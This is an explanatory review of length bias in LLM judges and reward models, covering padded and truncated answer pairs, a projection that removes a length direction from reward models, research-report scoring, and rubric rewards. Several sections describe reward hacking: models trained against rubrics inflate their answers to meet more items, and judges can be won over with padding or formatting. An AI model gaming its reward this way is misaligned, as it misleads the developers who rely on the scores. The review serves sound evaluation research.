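Soumik built two sets of answer pairs for *Judging the Judges*. The padded set has 50 pairs, covering mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual questions and instruction following. For each pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a base answer, averaging 64 words, and an expansion, averaging 178 words, that was meant to elaborate without adding new facts. The truncated set has 25 pairs, each with a comprehensive answer, averaging 485 words, and a copy that stops at a sentence boundary after about 40 per cent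 of the text.

A fair judge should call the padded pairs ties and choose the complete answer in the truncated ones. Soumik scores the padded set as the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer text minus the share in which it preferred the shorter. A judge that only counted words would score +1 on the padded set, but it would also choose the complete answer in every truncated pair, so success on the truncated set alone isn't evidence of fairness. The truncated set is useful when a judge scores near zero on the padded set, because a judge that doesn't notice missing content could also get that score.

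The table gives the padding score under three prompts. With the plain prompt, the judge gives a verdict with reasons. With the second, it writes a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The third adds five scoring criteria, and each comparison is run with the answers in both orders. The last column is the share of truncated pairs in which the judge chose the complete answer under the plain prompt.

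| Judge | Plain | Step by step | Steps, criteria and both orders | Chose complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 1.00 |

Soumik ran these tests between April and June 2025, so they don't cover any judge released since. The Claude model was snapshot 20250514. The names used for GPT-4o and the two Gemini models point to whatever version the provider is serving, so a later run could give different results.

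With 50 pairs, some of these scores are weak evidence. Under the plain prompt, Llama chose the longer text in 22 more pairs than the shorter, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20 more. Both leads are statistically significant however many ties there were, according to a sign test, which drops the ties and compares the rest with coin flips. Gemini 2.5 Flash's lead of 12 pairs is significant only if it called at least 20 pairs ties. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter text in six more pairs than the longer, which is significant only if it called the other 44 pairs ties. The safer reading is that Claude and GPT-4o showed no clear length preference under the plain prompt.

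The padded set is also flawed because in 16 of its 50 pairs, the attempted expansion came out shorter than the base answer. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so a judge that chose the base answer in one of them would count as preferring length. Parts of the paper still report that all five judges prefer concise text, which its corrected table contradicts.

Some readers may also prefer a 178-word explanation to a 64-word one with the same facts. Soumik tested human preferences only for formatting, showing two people 30 pairs with the same content in Markdown and in plain prose. They preferred Markdown 57 per cent of the time, while four of the five judges preferred it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. On the full set of formatting pairs, every judge except Llama preferred Markdown more strongly than it preferred length. A model could therefore gain more from the other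 judges by adding headings and lists than by adding words.

### Better agreement with people, more credit for padding

The more elaborate prompts were meant to make the judges more reliable. Claude's agreement with human verdicts on 400 MT-Bench comparisons did rise, from 58 per cent to 65.2 with step-by-step analysis and 69.5 with the full combination, but its padding score also rose, from −0.12 to +0.14. GPT-4o's agreement barely changed, from 65.0 per cent to 65.7, while its padding score rose from −0.04 to +0.28.

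Soumik suggests that the elaborate prompts may lead judges to see the longer answer as more thorough. The five criteria include "completeness" and "reasoning depth", which is consistent with this explanation, but the step-by-step prompt had a similar effect on GPT-4o without them. None of the prompts reduced the preference for length in all the judges. A developer who picks the prompt whose judgments best match people's could end up with a training signal that rewards padding more, so the developer needs to run the padding test on the exact prompt they will use.

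### Reward models that mark down long solutions

Soumik's pairs show which text a judge prefers. *One Bias After Another* measures how often length makes a reward model prefer a wrong answer, which is a more obvious harm. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 100 times. The researchers took one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). They then had the same model rewrite the correct solution to be two to three times longer with the same answer. These rewrites averaged 477 words.

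Accuracy is the share of problems on which the reward model scores the correct solution above the incorrect one. If length has no effect, accuracy should be the same for the concise and verbose versions.

The researchers also tried to remove the effect of length from inside each model. A reward model turns a text into a long list of numbers, the vector h, and computes the score from it. They averaged h over verbose correct solutions and over concise ones, took the difference and scaled it to length 1. This gives a direction p, and they replaced h with

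h′ = h − (p·h)p,

which deletes whatever part of h lies along p. If the score is a weighted sum w·h, this changes it by −(w·p)(p·h). Suppose that p·h is 3 for a verbose correct solution and 1 for a wrong one, and that w·p is −0.5. The direction then contributes −1.5 to the correct solution's score and −0.5 to the wrong one's, so verbosity costs the correct solution a point relative to its rival. Deleting the direction returns that point. With a positive w·p, the same operation takes away an unearned advantage.

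The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the deletion.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

DeBERTa's 83.7 per cent came from choosing the longer text, which happened to be the correct one. The model is at chance when the solutions have similar lengths. After the deletion, it was close to chance on both versions.

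All four newer models did worse when the correct solution was verbose, and AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 25 points. The models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbose answers, and the paper concludes that this can create the opposite bias. Deleting the direction recovered most of the lost accuracy in three of the models, but the 2.1-point gain for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant.

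Mistakes in the rewrites could also explain the drop, since a good reward model should mark them down. The paper describes checking the concise solutions for correctness but not the rewrites, and an 8-billion-parameter model may well introduce mistakes when asked to triple the length of a solution. The recovery after the deletion doesn't rule this out, because p captures every systematic difference between the rewrites and the originals, including any loss of quality.

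The newer models also don't prefer short text in general. The next table compares the gap from the experiment above with three correlations between reward and length. Two are measured among answers to the same prompt, with 64 ordinary samples per prompt. The third pools answers to different prompts from RewardBench 2, a benchmark of chosen and rejected answers.

| Reward model | Verbose minus concise accuracy | Same prompt, GSM8K | Same prompt, AlpacaEval | Pooled, RewardBench 2 |
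|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.297 | +0.168 | +0.611 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −0.024 | +0.088 | +0.465 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −0.005 | +0.065 | +0.296 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | +0.030 | −0.061 | +0.369 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | +0.022 | +0.134 | +0.267 |

Among ordinary samples for the same mathematics problem, length made almost no difference to the newer models' scores. On AlpacaEval prompts, three of the four scored longer answers slightly higher. The correlations pooled across prompts are clearly positive, but they may partly reflect that some prompts need longer answers than others. The penalty in the first experiment therefore seems specific to solutions that a model has deliberately inflated, and it doesn't show that newer reward models prefer short answers in general.

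The correction had mixed results when each reward model chose the best of 64 samples, a test that doesn't show whether a correction survives training. Average accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent, but all of that rise came from DeBERTa, which gained 3.6 points; the other four models changed by 0.2 points or less. On AlpacaEval, with a direction computed from long and short samples, the corrected choices beat the original ones for four models in length-controlled comparisons. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, they won 46.2 per cent of comparisons, significantly less than half.

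### Research reports of very different lengths

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found almost no relationship between length and score in reports that run to thousands of words, where a preference for length should be easy to see. GPT-5.2 scored 800 reports, written by 16 AI systems on 50 expert-level tasks, for fulfilment of the request, soundness of analysis, structure, style and ethics. The correlation between word count and the average score was −0.02. The rank correlation was 0.10, which is statistically significant with 800 reports but very small.

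An overall correlation near zero could hide a preference for long reports on some tasks and short ones on others, so Han and colleagues also calculated the correlation for each task. It was between −0.2 and 0.2 for 36 of the 50 tasks. If length and score were unrelated, only about 27 would be expected in that range, because each task had just 16 reports, so there is no sign of opposite biases cancelling out. The scores also don't look like noise, which would produce correlations near zero too. On a separate set of 45 reports, GPT-5.2's scores had an average correlation of 0.81 with experts' ratings.

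The scoring method may explain part of this. GPT-5.2 scores items from a fixed list of 101, each on a scale of 1 to 10. Some items concern coverage, such as whether the introduction states the topic, problem and significance. Once a report has done that, further text doesn't raise its score on that item. Other items concern the quality of what the report contains, so weak additions can lower the score. The judge also receives a list of the content experts expect for the task, and a report that lacks this content can't get a high score, whatever else it includes.

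The length analysis leaves out the part of DEER most likely to reward length. A separate dimension, information sufficiency, counts supported claims, citations and references. Each count N becomes a score of

min(⌊(N − 1)/D⌋ + 1, 10),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and D is 15 for claims, 10 for citations and 4 for references. A report with 30 counted claims scores 2 on that measure, one with 60 scores 4, and the maximum takes 136. The count of claims also includes statements that need no outside evidence, such as common knowledge and summaries of what the report has already covered. A long recap would therefore raise it. The same dimension includes the share of claims that outside evidence could verify, which a recap would lower, so the net effect of padding is unclear.

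The analysis also compares different reports and doesn't vary the length of any one of them. Systems that searched the web often scored lower on the five quality dimensions than the same models without search. If their reports were also longer, their lower quality could have hidden a modest bonus for length. Adding filler to a few dozen of the 800 reports and scoring them again would be a much more direct test.

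### Rubrics and the reward for mentioning more

A rubric, or checklist, breaks a judgement into items such as "mentions when to see a doctor". Many developers now use rubric scores as rewards. These scores can favour length more than GREEN does, because a rubric that lists only things to include has no penalty for false statements. If such a rubric has ten equally weighted items, a new paragraph with a one-in-five chance of meeting a missing item raises the expected score by two percentage points, however many mistakes it contains. If the rubric also has items that forbid something, such as "doesn't recommend a dose", the extra paragraph could lower the score.

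*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the pattern this predicts. During training against rubrics, average answers grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Across 500 prompts at eight points in training, longer answers met many more of the items that require something to be present, but length had essentially no relationship with items that require something to be absent. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics, answers grew from 2,067 characters to 3,444. The paper also connects the growth to its results on factual accuracy, since every additional claim is another chance to be wrong. It describes these relationships as correlations and doesn't claim that the rubrics caused the growth. Training copies of one model with different proportions of the two kinds of item would test whether they did.

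Rubric rewards don't always lengthen answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), the original model's answers averaged 683 tokens. Training with human-written rubrics cut this to 425, and training with the paper's more general rubrics cut it to 364. *Health-SCORE* notes that short answers can still exploit a rubric in other ways, for example by following a template.

Length may also have little effect on a rubric-following judge's scores beyond what the rubric items require. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) had six LLM judges grade six sets of answers, three from a model that averaged about 230 characters per answer and three from one that averaged about 520. The mean scores were 0.875 for the shorter sets and 0.868 for the longer ones. Among answers to the same question, though, each judge's median rank correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74. The paper's explanation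 is that answers that meet more criteria also tend to be longer, while a wordier style does not raise the score.

That explanation is plausible, but evidence from more than two writing styles would make it stronger. If the wordier model covered slightly fewer criteria, a small bonus for length could have raised its average to match the other model's.

Some benchmark designers adjust rubric scores for length. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios, estimated how much the score changed with length, and used that estimate to adjust the scores of ten models. In a simple version of the method, if asking for detail adds 1,000 characters and 5 points, a model whose answers run 400 characters over the reference length loses 2 points.

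As with the verbose prompts on AlpacaEval, the longer answers also contain more content, so the slope includes points they deserved. The researchers acknowledge this and present the adjusted scores as a sensitivity analysis that doesn't remove the influence of length. A slope estimated from padded answers, which add words but no new content that could meet an item, would come closer to measuring the effect of length alone on the judge's score.
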